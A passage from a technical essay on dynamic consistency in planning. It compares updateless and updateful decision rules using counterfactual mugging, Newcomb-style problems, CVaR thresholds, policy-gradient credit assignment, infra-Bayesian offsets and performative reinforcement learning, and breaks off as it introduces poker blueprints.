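At the start, a plan to bet on blue wins with probability exactly 2/3, because it wins on either blue or green, and those balls together make up two thirds of the urn. If there are few blue balls, there must be many green ones to offset them. After learning "not green", the planner no longer counts the green payoff, so nothing offsets a possible shortage of blue balls and it prefers red. A planner could keep the offset by carrying the payoff from the green branch along with the set of priors, as the infra-Bayesian update does.

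*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) uses a similar urn to compare two versions of the choice that differ only in what the ruled-out colour pays. If green pays nothing in the urn above, red is the better bet at the start as well, guaranteeing 1/3 rather than 1/6. The replanner bets on red in both versions, so changing the payoff on green distinguishes the two rules, just as changing the tails payoff does in counterfactual mugging.

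Epstein and Schneider's general remedy is to enlarge the set of priors until it is rectangular. For the urn, this produces the last column of the table, where red is the better bet from the start. But the enlarged set includes priors that put the share of red balls anywhere from 1/5 to 5/9, although the planner knows that it is exactly 1/3. The planner becomes consistent by ignoring this fact and accepting a guarantee of 1/2 when 2/3 was available. Epstein and Schneider themselves conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings.

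They consider it natural where beliefs concern one step at a time. Suppose a quantity keeps moving up or down by 1, and the planner knows only that the chance of moving up at each step is between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever has happened before. These beliefs already form a rectangular set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that with such a set, every policy that is optimal after each observation is also optimal at the start. The converse holds if every prior gives every observation a positive probability. Nested risk measures use the same structure, and Chávez and Li (2026) note in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* that these measures are closely related to worst-case planning over rectangular sets.

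### What practitioners choose

Chong and colleagues cite Alexander Shapiro's principle that a scenario should not influence a planner's decisions once the planner knows it has been ruled out. This principle requires planners to follow the updateful rule. It fits an organization that judges each situation as it arises, but it conflicts with an objective that explicitly concerns the total over all branches.

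The nested approach is also more convenient. Chávez and Li point out that ordinary dynamic programming does not work for most risk measures of the total unless the planner adds something to the state, such as the cost so far. Nested measures satisfy a Bellman equation, which is why they are preferred in the paper on training language models. However, Rojas and Lee (2025) note in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that nested measures are typically hard to interpret, whereas people can understand a risk measure of the total, which is its main appeal.

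Both objectives have advocates in finance. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, trained neural networks to hedge a one-year option on several assets with daily trades. The network trained on the CVaR of the final result was better at limiting risk at the end of the year. The network trained on nested CVaR had lower risk over shorter horizons, and its risk fell steadily as the option approached maturity, while the other network's risk rose. Zhang and Godin take this as a reason to use consistent objectives.

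*Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) keeps the risk of the total profit or loss as the objective. Trading desks have to report CVaR at prescribed levels, set limits on several depths of loss, and revise their aversion to risk over time, so Cherrat and colleagues learn the whole distribution of profits and losses before applying the risk measure. In their tests, direct policy search came within 2% of reference solutions from dynamic programming.

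The choice between the two papers' approaches depends on whether the owner cares about risk before maturity. A desk that may have to close its position early, or answer for its risk at every date, has good reason to use the nested objective and accept a slightly worse final result in exchange for lower risk along the way. If only the result at maturity matters, the nested objective sacrifices some of what the owner wants, so it is better to optimize the total and prevent the planner from revising the policy later.

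## Computing the whole policy in advance

An owner who wants a planner to follow the ex ante optimal policy first has to find it among all possible policies. There are usually far too many to compare one by one.

### Counting policies

Suppose a machine takes ten yes-or-no readings and then chooses between two actions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories of readings, and a policy fixes an action for each one. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and an eleventh reading would square that number.

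If the problem meets the conditions under which the two rules agree, an engineer does not need to search through these policies. Each history adds its own term to the prior value, so the engineer can choose the better action at each history separately, with only 2,048 evaluations. When there are several decisions in a row, Bellman's recursion does this by working backwards from the last step. This shortcut works only if the instruction at one history does not change the payoffs at others.

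The problem does not split this way in the cases where the ex ante rule matters most. In counterfactual mugging, the recursion stored "refuse" at heads without counting how refusing affects the outcome at tails. When instructions interact like this, the search has to compare combinations of instructions.

Recursion can still help when a predictor responds to only a few instructions. If it responds to ten of the machine's 1,024 instructions, an engineer can try all 1,024 combinations of settings for those ten, optimize the rest by recursion each time, and keep the best result. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor responds to only one instruction, so two runs are enough.

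### Why scoring each action by the prior is not enough

Dai's first version, UDT1, keeps the prior but chooses only the action needed now. With two actions, it needs two evaluations instead of 2¹⁰²⁴. It handles counterfactual mugging correctly because the agent has a choice at only one history.

It can fail when two instructions have to match. In the earlier choice between $10 and $20, the agent gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount if the coin had landed the other way.

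| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $20 | 0 |
| $20 | $10 | 0 |

To evaluate its answer on heads, a UDT1 agent needs a belief about its answer on tails. Let q be the probability it assigns to asking for $20 on tails. Asking for $20 on heads is then worth 20q, and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent asks for $20 only if q is above 1/3. If q is 0.2, asking for $20 is worth $4 and asking for $10 is worth $8, so the agent asks for $10. If it has the same belief about its answer on heads, it also asks for $10 on tails. Each answer is the best reply to the other, but the agent earns $10 when it could have earned $20.

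The agent never updated on the coin, so updating did not cause this failure. In McAllister's formal statement, both versions of Dai's theory use a function that gives the probability of each course of events. In UDT1 the function takes one input and one output, whereas in the second version, UDT1.1, it takes a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. A UDT1.1 agent doesn't need q, because each mapping specifies both answers. It compares the four payoffs in the table and picks $20 on both sides.

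A UDT1 agent that starts with q above 1/3 also earns $20, but the rule doesn't guarantee that q will be that high. UDT1.1 doesn't depend on q, but it has to search a much larger space, since the number of mappings from inputs to outputs is the number of outputs raised to the power of the number of inputs.

### Explicit MPC

Explicit MPC also produces a complete table of actions in advance, but it does so by solving the replanner's problem for every state. For the earlier doubling example with a two-step window, the replanner's control u at each state x is:

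- u = 0 if x is between −0.125 and 0.125
- u = 0.2 − 1.6x if x is above 0.125
- u = −0.2 − 1.6x if x is below −0.125

A machine that stores these three formulas doesn't have to solve anything while it runs, but it acts just as the replanner did, so it drifts to the same poor resting state.

A stored table also preserves the effects of any updating used to compute it. If an engineer fills in a table for counterfactual mugging by asking which action is best once the coin has landed heads, the engineer will enter "refuse". The table has the same form as an updateless agent's, but its entries were chosen using the posterior.

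### Searching by average return

When there are too many policies to list, a program can run one policy through many complete episodes, average the total rewards, and adjust the policy to raise that average. The average estimates the policy's ex ante score, Σ P(z | π) U(z). A reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards, can therefore optimize a policy ex ante even if its designer doesn't know the updateless rule.

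*Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025), an older paper newly posted online, describes such a search. Adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the probability of each action after each observation. The program estimates how the average reward changes with each parameter, then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average reward. It can learn from a single long run and doesn't need to know the hidden state of the environment.

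Baxter and Bartlett prefer following the slope to learning the value of each state because small errors in the values can lead to large losses. If the estimates are off by at most ε and the discount factor is α, a planner that uses them can lose as much as 2αε/(1 − α), which is 198ε when α = 0.99. But the search may stop at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves.

The $10 or $20 problem has a local optimum of this kind. If the policy asks for $20 with probability a on heads and b on tails, its average return is

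20ab + 10(1 − a)(1 − b).

The slope is 30b − 10 with respect to a and 30a − 10 with respect to b. If a search starts with both probabilities at 0.2, both slopes are −4 and it ends at "always ask for $10". If it starts with both at 0.5, the slopes are +5 and it ends at $20. The dividing line is again 1/3, so a search that scores whole policies can still repeat UDT1's mistake. Running the search from several starting points solves this small problem, but isn't guaranteed to find the best policy when there are millions of parameters.

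### What the training episodes have to contain

Counterfactual mugging can serve as a training environment. Each episode begins with the coin toss, and Omega predicts the policy's answer by simulating it. If the policy pays with probability p, the average return is 4,950p, so gradient ascent on that return trains the policy to pay.

Suppose the engineer instead builds the training set from recorded requests for $100. Every episode then begins after the coin lands heads, so the average return is −100p and the policy learns to refuse. Selecting episodes by what the agent has observed has the same effect as conditioning on the observation.

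The way a program estimates the slope can cause the same problem. Standard policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that came with it. On heads, paying loses $100. On tails, the agent takes no action of its own, so the program has no action to credit with the $10,000. It estimates the slope as ½ × (−100) = −50, while the true slope is 4,950. It therefore trains the policy to refuse, even as the average return falls. The engineer can correct this by recording the simulated answer as one of the policy's actions, so that the answer is credited with the $10,000. This adds the missing 5,000 to the estimate.

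The training that shifted Kimi K2.6 towards causal decision theory left out a similar term, which would have credited an answer for making the other answers in its group more cooperative too.

The choice of policy also depends on which rewards a program credits to each action. Suppose a predictor pays the agent $10,000 at the first step if it predicts that the agent will hand over $100 at the second. Many programs credit an action only with later rewards, because in an ordinary environment an action can't affect earlier ones and counting them only adds noise. By that method, paying scores −100 and refusing scores 0. If the program credits the action with the reward of the whole episode, paying scores 9,900 and refusing still scores 0. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) associates whole-episode credit with a form of updateless behaviour and future-reward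 credit with updateful behaviour.

Whole-episode credit works here only if the predictor foresees the agent's actual action. If the predictor has only the probability p and draws its own sample, the early payment is unrelated to the agent's action in that episode. On average, the program then trains the agent to refuse under either method.

### What value-based learners converge to

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the value of each action in each state and mostly choose the one with the highest estimate. Q-learning is the best-known example. In the paper's policy-dependent environments, rewards and later states can depend on the policy's action probabilities.

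Self-driving cars illustrate the problem. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the careful style may do better. But once many cars always drive carefully and people know it, other drivers may cut them off. The experiment compared two actions under a mixed policy, so it could not show how well a policy of always driving carefully would work.

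Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner keeps exploring, ends up with accurate estimates and chooses the best action by those estimates, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is best, given that the agent is following it.

Their version of Newcomb's problem shows how this can go wrong. If the policy takes one box with probability p, taking one box is worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 5 + 10p. Both boxes are better by 5 whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both, which is worth 5. But the average return of the policy is

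p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

so the best policy is to take one box, which is worth 10. The learner can't settle on it while it continues to explore. If the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary one. The learner then learns to take one box, provided the predictor is accurate enough.

In other problems, the best policy is ratifiable, but the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to one of them according to a prediction based on the agent's policy. Survival is worth 10, and the best policy is to choose each city half the time. A second version has unequal payoffs.

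| Problem | Ratifiable policies and their values | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes: 5 | Take one box: 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city with probability 1/2: 5 | The same |
| Death in Damascus, unequal payoffs | Aleppo with probability 2/3: 6.67 | The same |
| Coordination game | Always A: 2; always B: 1; A with probability 1/3: 0.67 | Always A: 2 |

The coordination game has the same structure as the $10 or $20 problem, and the same probability of 1/3 appears in it.

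Bell and colleagues compared two common ways of choosing actions. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally explores at random. In Death in Damascus, it therefore never chooses both cities equally often and can't converge. A softmax learner gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability and gradually becomes less random. In simulations of the version with unequal payoffs, it reliably found the best policy if the randomness fell slowly enough.

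Slow cooling doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, and proved that a slowly cooled softmax learner almost surely never settles on it. They also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities as the learner, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. The ε-greedy learner moved between actions in ever longer cycles, though they could not prove that it would never settle.

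They left policy-gradient methods for later work. They cited earlier results showing that a learner that assigns values directly to policies usually ends up with the best policy among those it considers.

### Later work on optimal and stable policies

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes another kind of agent that learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that an infra-Bayesian agent found the best policy for the same problem by scoring a grid of whole policies.

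A separate line of research began with *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022), which studies settings where deploying a policy changes the environment. Its method finds a new policy for the changed environment, deploys it, and repeats. Under certain assumptions, this process converges to a *performatively stable* policy, one that is best in the environment it creates. Performative stability is close to ratifiability and has the same weakness.

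Suppose a planner can take a guaranteed 0.5 or raid a store, where a raid earns 1 if the guard is unprepared and 0 otherwise. The policy raids with probability p, and the guard is prepared with the same probability, so the average return is 0.5 + 0.5p − p². The stable policy raids half the time, because raiding and playing safe are then both worth 0.5, and it therefore earns no more than never raiding. The best policy raids a quarter of the time and earns 0.5625.

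Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best policy instead. Their method makes small changes to a policy and compares how each version performs in the environment it creates. They prove that the method comes close to the best policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and the objective includes a large enough bonus for random behaviour. The bonus changes the objective, so the resulting policy may not be the best for the original rewards.

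In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derive the two terms missing from the standard slope. One measures how the policy changes the rewards, and the other measures how it changes the probabilities of later states. To use them, an engineer has to know or estimate how the environment responds to the policy. In experiments, their method did better than methods that aim for stability, but its theoretical guarantee is weak. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor γ, the guarantee allows a shortfall of order 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible total reward.

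*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a learner that mixes several policies can always reach a weak form of stability, even if the environment responds abruptly. Mandal also constructs an environment where no mixture reaches a stronger form, which rules out gains from switching to any other policy. Even the stronger form measures those gains in the environments created by the current policies, so taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem satisfies it, although doing so earns only half as much as the best policy.

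### What a policy search can miss

A program can find only the policies it can represent. In Death in Damascus, a program that searches only fixed choices gets 0 because it misses the even mixture, which is worth 5. Such restrictions are often unavoidable. For example, poker programs that compute a strategy in advance may have to treat similar hands alike.

Allowing more policies makes it harder to tell which is best. If 1,000 policies are all truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 3.2. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, abramdemski (2017) therefore adds candidates slowly enough for the estimates to remain reliable. Testing the selected policy again on new episodes gives a less biased estimate of its value.

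Training also gives no direct guidance about situations that never occur in it. If no episode contains a predictor like Omega, policies that differ only in whether they would pay Omega earn the same average return. Whether the trained agent would pay then depends on how it generalizes from other situations.

Rare branches cause a milder version of this problem. If a branch has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a batch of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of missing it. An engineer can sample the branch more often and reduce its weight in the average to compensate. Without the lower weight, the search optimizes the policy for a different prior.

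## Making a replanner keep to the policy chosen in advance

A planner that finds the ex ante optimal policy but chooses again after each observation will abandon that policy wherever replanning leads to a different action, unless it carries something from the start that changes its later choices. It can carry the policy itself, a single number, a record of what the unrealized branches were worth, or a belief about where it is.

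### Storing the policy or binding the planner

The most direct method is to store the policy and stop replanning. For the machine with ten yes-or-no readings, the stored policy is a table of 1,024 actions. This method works for any objective, with or without a predictor, and the machine needs no probabilities while it runs.

A machine that only looks up actions in a precomputed table cannot improve on them. If the engineer had time for only a rough search, the machine can't use spare time later to find a better action for the history it has reached. If it observes something that the model ruled out, the table has no useful entry. The machine could keep the original prior and recompute the whole policy after each observation, but it would also recompute actions for histories that can no longer occur.

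Binding leaves the replanner running but changes its payoffs. In counterfactual mugging, a penalty of more than $100 for refusing to pay is enough. In the earlier CVaR example, the planner has avoided a cost of 10 and chooses between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 or 5. The replanner values the gamble as a cost of 3.33, so a fine of more than 0.67 for gambling makes it choose the sure cost. The planner never pays the fine because it never gambles. However, the engineer has to find every history where the replanner would deviate, and someone has to be able to enforce the penalty.

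Binding can also come too late. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. No commitment the agent makes after birth can change the prediction, so a causal decision theorist never sees a benefit in committing to take only one box.

### Carrying one number

For CVaR, the planner can go on choosing step by step if it remembers one number. This is the threshold τ in the earlier formula, which gives CVaR as the minimum over τ of

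τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / α,

where Z is the total cost and α is 3/4 in the example. For a fixed τ, this is the expectation of an ordinary function of the total cost, so the earlier agreement result applies. The planner therefore has to choose τ and the policy together at the start, and then leave τ alone. In the example, the formula gives these values:

| τ | Plan to take the sure 4 | Plan to gamble |
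|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.33 | 8.33 |
| 2 | 8.67 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.33 |
| 6 | 8.67 | 8.67 |

The lowest value is 8, so the planner fixes τ = 4. At the choice, it compares each option's expected excess over 4, divided by α. This is 0 for the sure cost, which has no excess. Half the time, the gamble exceeds 4 by 1, which gives 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. The planner therefore takes the sure cost, as the ex ante optimal policy requires.

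The ordinary replanner gambles because, once it has avoided the 10, it solves for τ again and gets 0.

A small error in τ does no harm here, since any value between 3 and 5 leads to the sure cost. But τ can still be hard to find. For any τ between 0 and 3, the better of the two plans is the gamble at 8.33, so a search that starts at τ = 1 and tries only small changes finds no improvement and may stop there.

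If costs arrive over several steps, the planner also has to keep track of what it has spent. Chávez and Li add this accumulated cost, x, to the state. Write f(z) for τ + max(z − τ, 0) / α. When a step costs c, their method charges the planner

f(x + c) − f(x).

These charges add up to f(total cost) − f(0) over the whole process. Since f(0) is the same for every policy, Bellman's recursion on the charges finds the best policy for that τ. Repeating the recursion for different values of τ and keeping the best result minimizes CVaR.

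Suppose the planner in the example had paid a fee of 3 before reaching the choice. Every total would be 3 higher, and the best threshold τ would be 7. The planner would still have 4 left before reaching the threshold, so it would face the same comparison as before. For CVaR, the planner can summarize its past spending in a single number, the difference between τ and the amount spent. Chávez and Li prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and the accumulated cost, and that it doesn't need to randomize.

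The stored threshold is less sensitive to rare disasters than CVaR itself. The best τ is a quantile of the total cost, and Shapiro and Li point out that outliers barely affect quantiles, whereas a tiny probability of a large enough loss can change CVaR by any amount. If the cost of 10 in the example were 1,000, CVaR would rise from 8 to 668, but the best threshold would still be 4.

The same construction works for any risk measure that can be written as the minimum, over some parameters, of the expected value of a function of the total cost. Some worst-case measures have this form with two parameters instead of one. A rival method adds the risk level, rather than the accumulated cost, to the state, but Chávez and Li note that its equations turned out to be valid only for evaluating a given policy, not for finding the best one.

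Learning such a policy can require many samples. With T stages and a cost of at most 1 per stage, Chávez and Li's general bound on the number of samples grows with T⁴L²/ε², where ε is the tolerated error and L is the steepest slope of f. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so at α = 0.05 the bound is about 400 times the bound for expected cost.

A threshold doesn't help in counterfactual mugging because the objective is already an expectation, so the planner has no τ to remember. It needs the payoff it would get if the coin lands tails.

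### Carrying the value of unrealized branches

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) introduce a theory in which a planner holds a set of hypotheses and scores each policy by how well it does under the hypothesis that is worst for it. They found no good update rule that would keep the planner dynamically consistent when it held a plain set of environments, so they attached a number to each hypothesis.

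A hypothesis is then a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a weight, and b is an offset, meaning value that no longer depends on what happens next. If f gives the return from each history, the hypothesis assigns the score λE_μ[f] + b. After an observation, the planner replaces

(λμ, b) with (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The product μL keeps the original probabilities of the histories that fit, without rescaling them to add to 1. The function g gives the returns from the histories that the observation has ruled out, and μ((1 − L)g) is their contribution to the expected return. This rule adds that contribution to the offset, whereas a Bayesian planner discards it.

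The earlier urn shows what the offset does. A third of the balls are red, a green ball pays 1, and otherwise the planner bets on red or blue. After learning that the ball is not green, the planner has these scores at the two extremes:

| Share of blue balls | Offset from green | Bet on red | Bet on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 | 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 |
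| Worst case | | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The planner therefore keeps to its original plan of betting on blue. Checking the two extremes is enough because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, the update is linear and so creates no new extreme points.

The full rule then subtracts one amount from all the scores and divides them by another, which leaves their order unchanged.

With only one hypothesis and no predictor, the offset is the same for every action and cancels out of the comparison, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. A single offset would also cancel in counterfactual mugging. If the planner adds $5,000 for tails to both options, refusing is still better by $50, which is the $100 payment weighted by the probability of heads. The offset has to depend on the policy, with $5,000 added for paying and nothing for refusing. After seeing heads, the planner then values paying at $4,950, as it did before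 the toss.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the same series, generalizes this by assigning a set of hypotheses to each policy. It proves that the updated planner ranks any two ways of continuing from a history as the original planner would, if the rest of the policy stays fixed. It also proves that choosing by the updated planner's scores gives the policy with the best worst case over a set of policy-dependent environments. If the set has one member, this is the ex ante optimal policy. The second proof requires that changes to what the policy does in the distant future have little effect on what happens now.

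To use this update, the planner has to know what its policy would do at histories that did not occur. The post concedes that real agents don't fully know this, and treats the requirement as a theoretical ideal. In the $10 or $20 problem, a planner whose stored instruction for tails is "ask for $10" will also ask for $10 after heads. It is dynamically consistent but keeps to a bad policy. The update protects a good policy that the planner already has, but it may not find one by changing one instruction at a time.

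### Fixed predictions instead of separate offsets

The same post describes a way to avoid a separate offset for each policy. The planner replaces the policy-dependent environment with several ordinary ones, each containing a fixed prediction. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. Because the planner scores each policy by its worst environment, an environment where the agent would contradict the prediction never determines the score.

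Counterfactual mugging has two environments, one in which Omega predicted that the agent would pay and one in which it predicted that the agent would refuse. After heads, their offsets are 5,000 and 0 respectively, whatever the agent does next.

| Action after heads | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4,950 | Infinite | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

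This works because the agent has a chance to contradict either prediction. It fails for the transparent boxes if the predictor is perfect. If the fixed prediction is that the agent would take both boxes, the million never appears, so the agent can't contradict the prediction. The worst case is then $1,000 for both policies, and the planner has no reason to prefer leaving the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. A small, known error rate fixes this, because the million then sometimes appears despite that prediction. For a perfect predictor, the post gives that situation an infinitesimal probability, which is enough for the infinite reward to count.

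All these calculations assume that the planner starts with the right model of the predictor. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 series by Brittany Gelb, addresses learning by formalizing counterfactual mugging and several versions of Newcomb's problem for an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly.

### What the 2026 implementation tested

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first program that implements these ideas as a reinforcement learning agent. It stores the extreme hypotheses, scores each policy on a list of candidates by its worst case, acts on the best one, and updates. With a single hypothesis, its results exactly matched a Bayesian agent's on four test problems.

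In the Newcomb experiment, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is right with probability r, taking only the opaque box is worth 10r on average and taking both is worth 1 + 10(1 − r), so the two are equal at r = 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which is optimal. This result supports scoring whole policies. But the experiment did not test the update rule, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and the program did not update its hypotheses.

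A second experiment did involve learning. The agent chooses repeatedly between two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a safe world, that is all. In a risky world, the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky and prepared for the worse case, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite probability. Regret is the expected shortfall from an agent that knows which world it is in. For agents that always took the action they rated best, the results were:

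| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding a trap that was rarely present, and its regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each choice of the poorer arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices.

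The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage in risky worlds also depends on the Bayesian agent's prior. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world loses about 9.6 in expectation. A Bayesian agent that has identified the better arm should avoid the trapped arm if it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 0.4 / (0.4 + 9.6) = 4%. The large advantage was over a Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 1% when the true probability was 99%. A moderately cautious prior would probably have prevented most of the losses.

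The program handles only problems in which the state doesn't change, with a finite number of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to later work. A replanner is most likely to abandon its original policy in those decisions, so the experiments don't yet show that carrying offsets keeps a practical planner consistent.

### Believing that one may be the simulation

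A planner can also keep its objective and keep updating, but change its beliefs about where it is. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent, only if the coin lands tails, and the copy sees "heads". An agent that sees "heads" can't tell whether it is the real agent after heads or the copy after tails. Exactly one of them sees "heads" whichever way the coin lands, so the agent gives each possibility a probability of ½.

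If the agent is the real one, paying costs it $100. If it is the copy, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. The expected gain is again $4,950, so even a causal decision theorist pays, provided that the copy cares about the real agent's money. The agent's belief in effect reverses the update, because after seeing "heads" the agent once again gives tails a probability of ½.

The probabilities depend on how Omega works. Suppose it runs the copy before every toss. There is then always one copy, but a real agent sees heads only half the time. Cooper and colleagues use a rule called Generalised Thirding, which assigns probabilities in proportion to how many times each situation is expected to occur. The agent is then the copy with probability 2/3. If it is the copy, its payment earns $10,000 only if the coin will land tails, so the expected gain is

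⅓ × (−100) + ⅔ × ½ × 10,000 = 3,300.

This is two thirds of 4,950, and the agent still pays. Its choice matches the policy chosen in advance because, when the predictor works by running copies, the causal gain from an action is proportional to how fast the policy's ex ante value rises as the policy shifts towards that action. No small shift can improve an ex ante optimal policy, so a causal planner with these beliefs has no reason to deviate from it.

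Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors that don't run copies. If the predictor's response is a suitable polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, the agent can reason as if the predictor ran a fixed number of copies and reacted to what they did. If the response is only differentiable, the agent can imagine a different set of copies for each policy, chosen to match the effect of small changes to that policy. In both cases, a causal planner can settle on any ex ante optimal policy.

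They can also include very bad ones. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. On each occasion she behaves as if she had sampled Dorothea's choice three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea therefore believes that she is herself with probability 1/7 and one of the six samples with probability 6/7. A causal planner with these beliefs can settle on any of three policies:

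| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available to Dorothea, and the middle one is the worst. To choose among the three, she has to compare their ex ante values, the calculation that the beliefs were meant to replace.

The method fails when the predictor's response jumps. Suppose Omega rewards only agents that pay with probability exactly 1. An agent that pays with probability 0.999 would pass 100 trial runs about 90% of the time, so no finite number of copies reproduces Omega's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for some problem with a jump, no beliefs can support the ex ante optimal policy while meeting two conditions. The first is that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist, and believes that its own choice affects what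 that copy does. The second is that it gives no probability to situations that cannot occur. They also show that the copies must randomize independently of one another.

Whether an engineer should install such beliefs also depends on how Omega makes its prediction. They are reasonable if Omega runs a copy of the agent. If Omega instead proves a theorem about the agent's code, nobody in the tails branch sees "heads", and the agent has to identify with a step in Omega's reasoning. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything certain to match its choice, but that belief is much more contestable than the belief that one may be a simulation. The CVaR example has no predictor, so this method does not help there.

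### What each method requires

| Method | What the planner carries | Computation | What it must know about unrealized branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | An action for every history | All in advance | Everything, but only in advance |
| Binding | A penalty for deviating | Ordinary replanning | Nothing once the penalty is in place |
| Threshold | What remains of τ | One recursion for each τ tried | Nothing beyond τ |
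| Offsets | A value for each hypothesis or policy, plus the rest of the policy | Worst case over hypotheses for each option | Their expected returns and its own instructions there |
| Beliefs about location | A model of how the predictor responds | A search for policies that support themselves | How its choice would affect them through the predictor |

For CVaR, the threshold is the best choice because it summarizes everything the planner needs from the other branches in one number. Offsets would also work, but the planner needs one for each of the imagined opponent's extreme options, and the number of options can grow quickly with the number of outcomes. In the example, the opponent can multiply each probability by at most 4/3 and has three extreme options. A planner that carries an offset for each also takes the sure cost, at 8 versus 8.33 for the alternative.

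When a predictor is involved, a stored policy is the safest method if the problem is small enough to solve in advance. Offsets are more useful when the planner needs to keep computing as it acts, but someone has to supply values for branches the planner will never see. Poker programs need such values on a large scale and use modified subproblems called gadget games to handle this. Beliefs about location don't require these values, but they are the least reliable way to reach the best policy, because a planner can have exactly the right beliefs and still settle on a bad policy.

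## Poker programs: re-solving during play without losing the guarantee

Poker programs are the clearest working example of planners that re-solve during play and still keep the guarantee of a strategy chosen in advance. They do this by storing a value for each hand the opponent might hold, which is a practical way to carry forward values from branches that play did not reach.

### Blueprints and subgames

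Poker is an *imperfect-information game*, because each player holds cards that the other cannot see. Game theorists call a policy a *strategy*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far its average result, calculated before any cards are dealt, falls short of that value against the opponent who responds to it best.

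Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly. Programs therefore start with a simplified version of the game that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. They solve it in advance to get a rough strategy for the whole game, called the *blueprint*. Used alone, a blueprint can be very weak. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports tests in which three strong programs of this type lost far more to a simple search for weaknesses than they would have lost by folding every hand.

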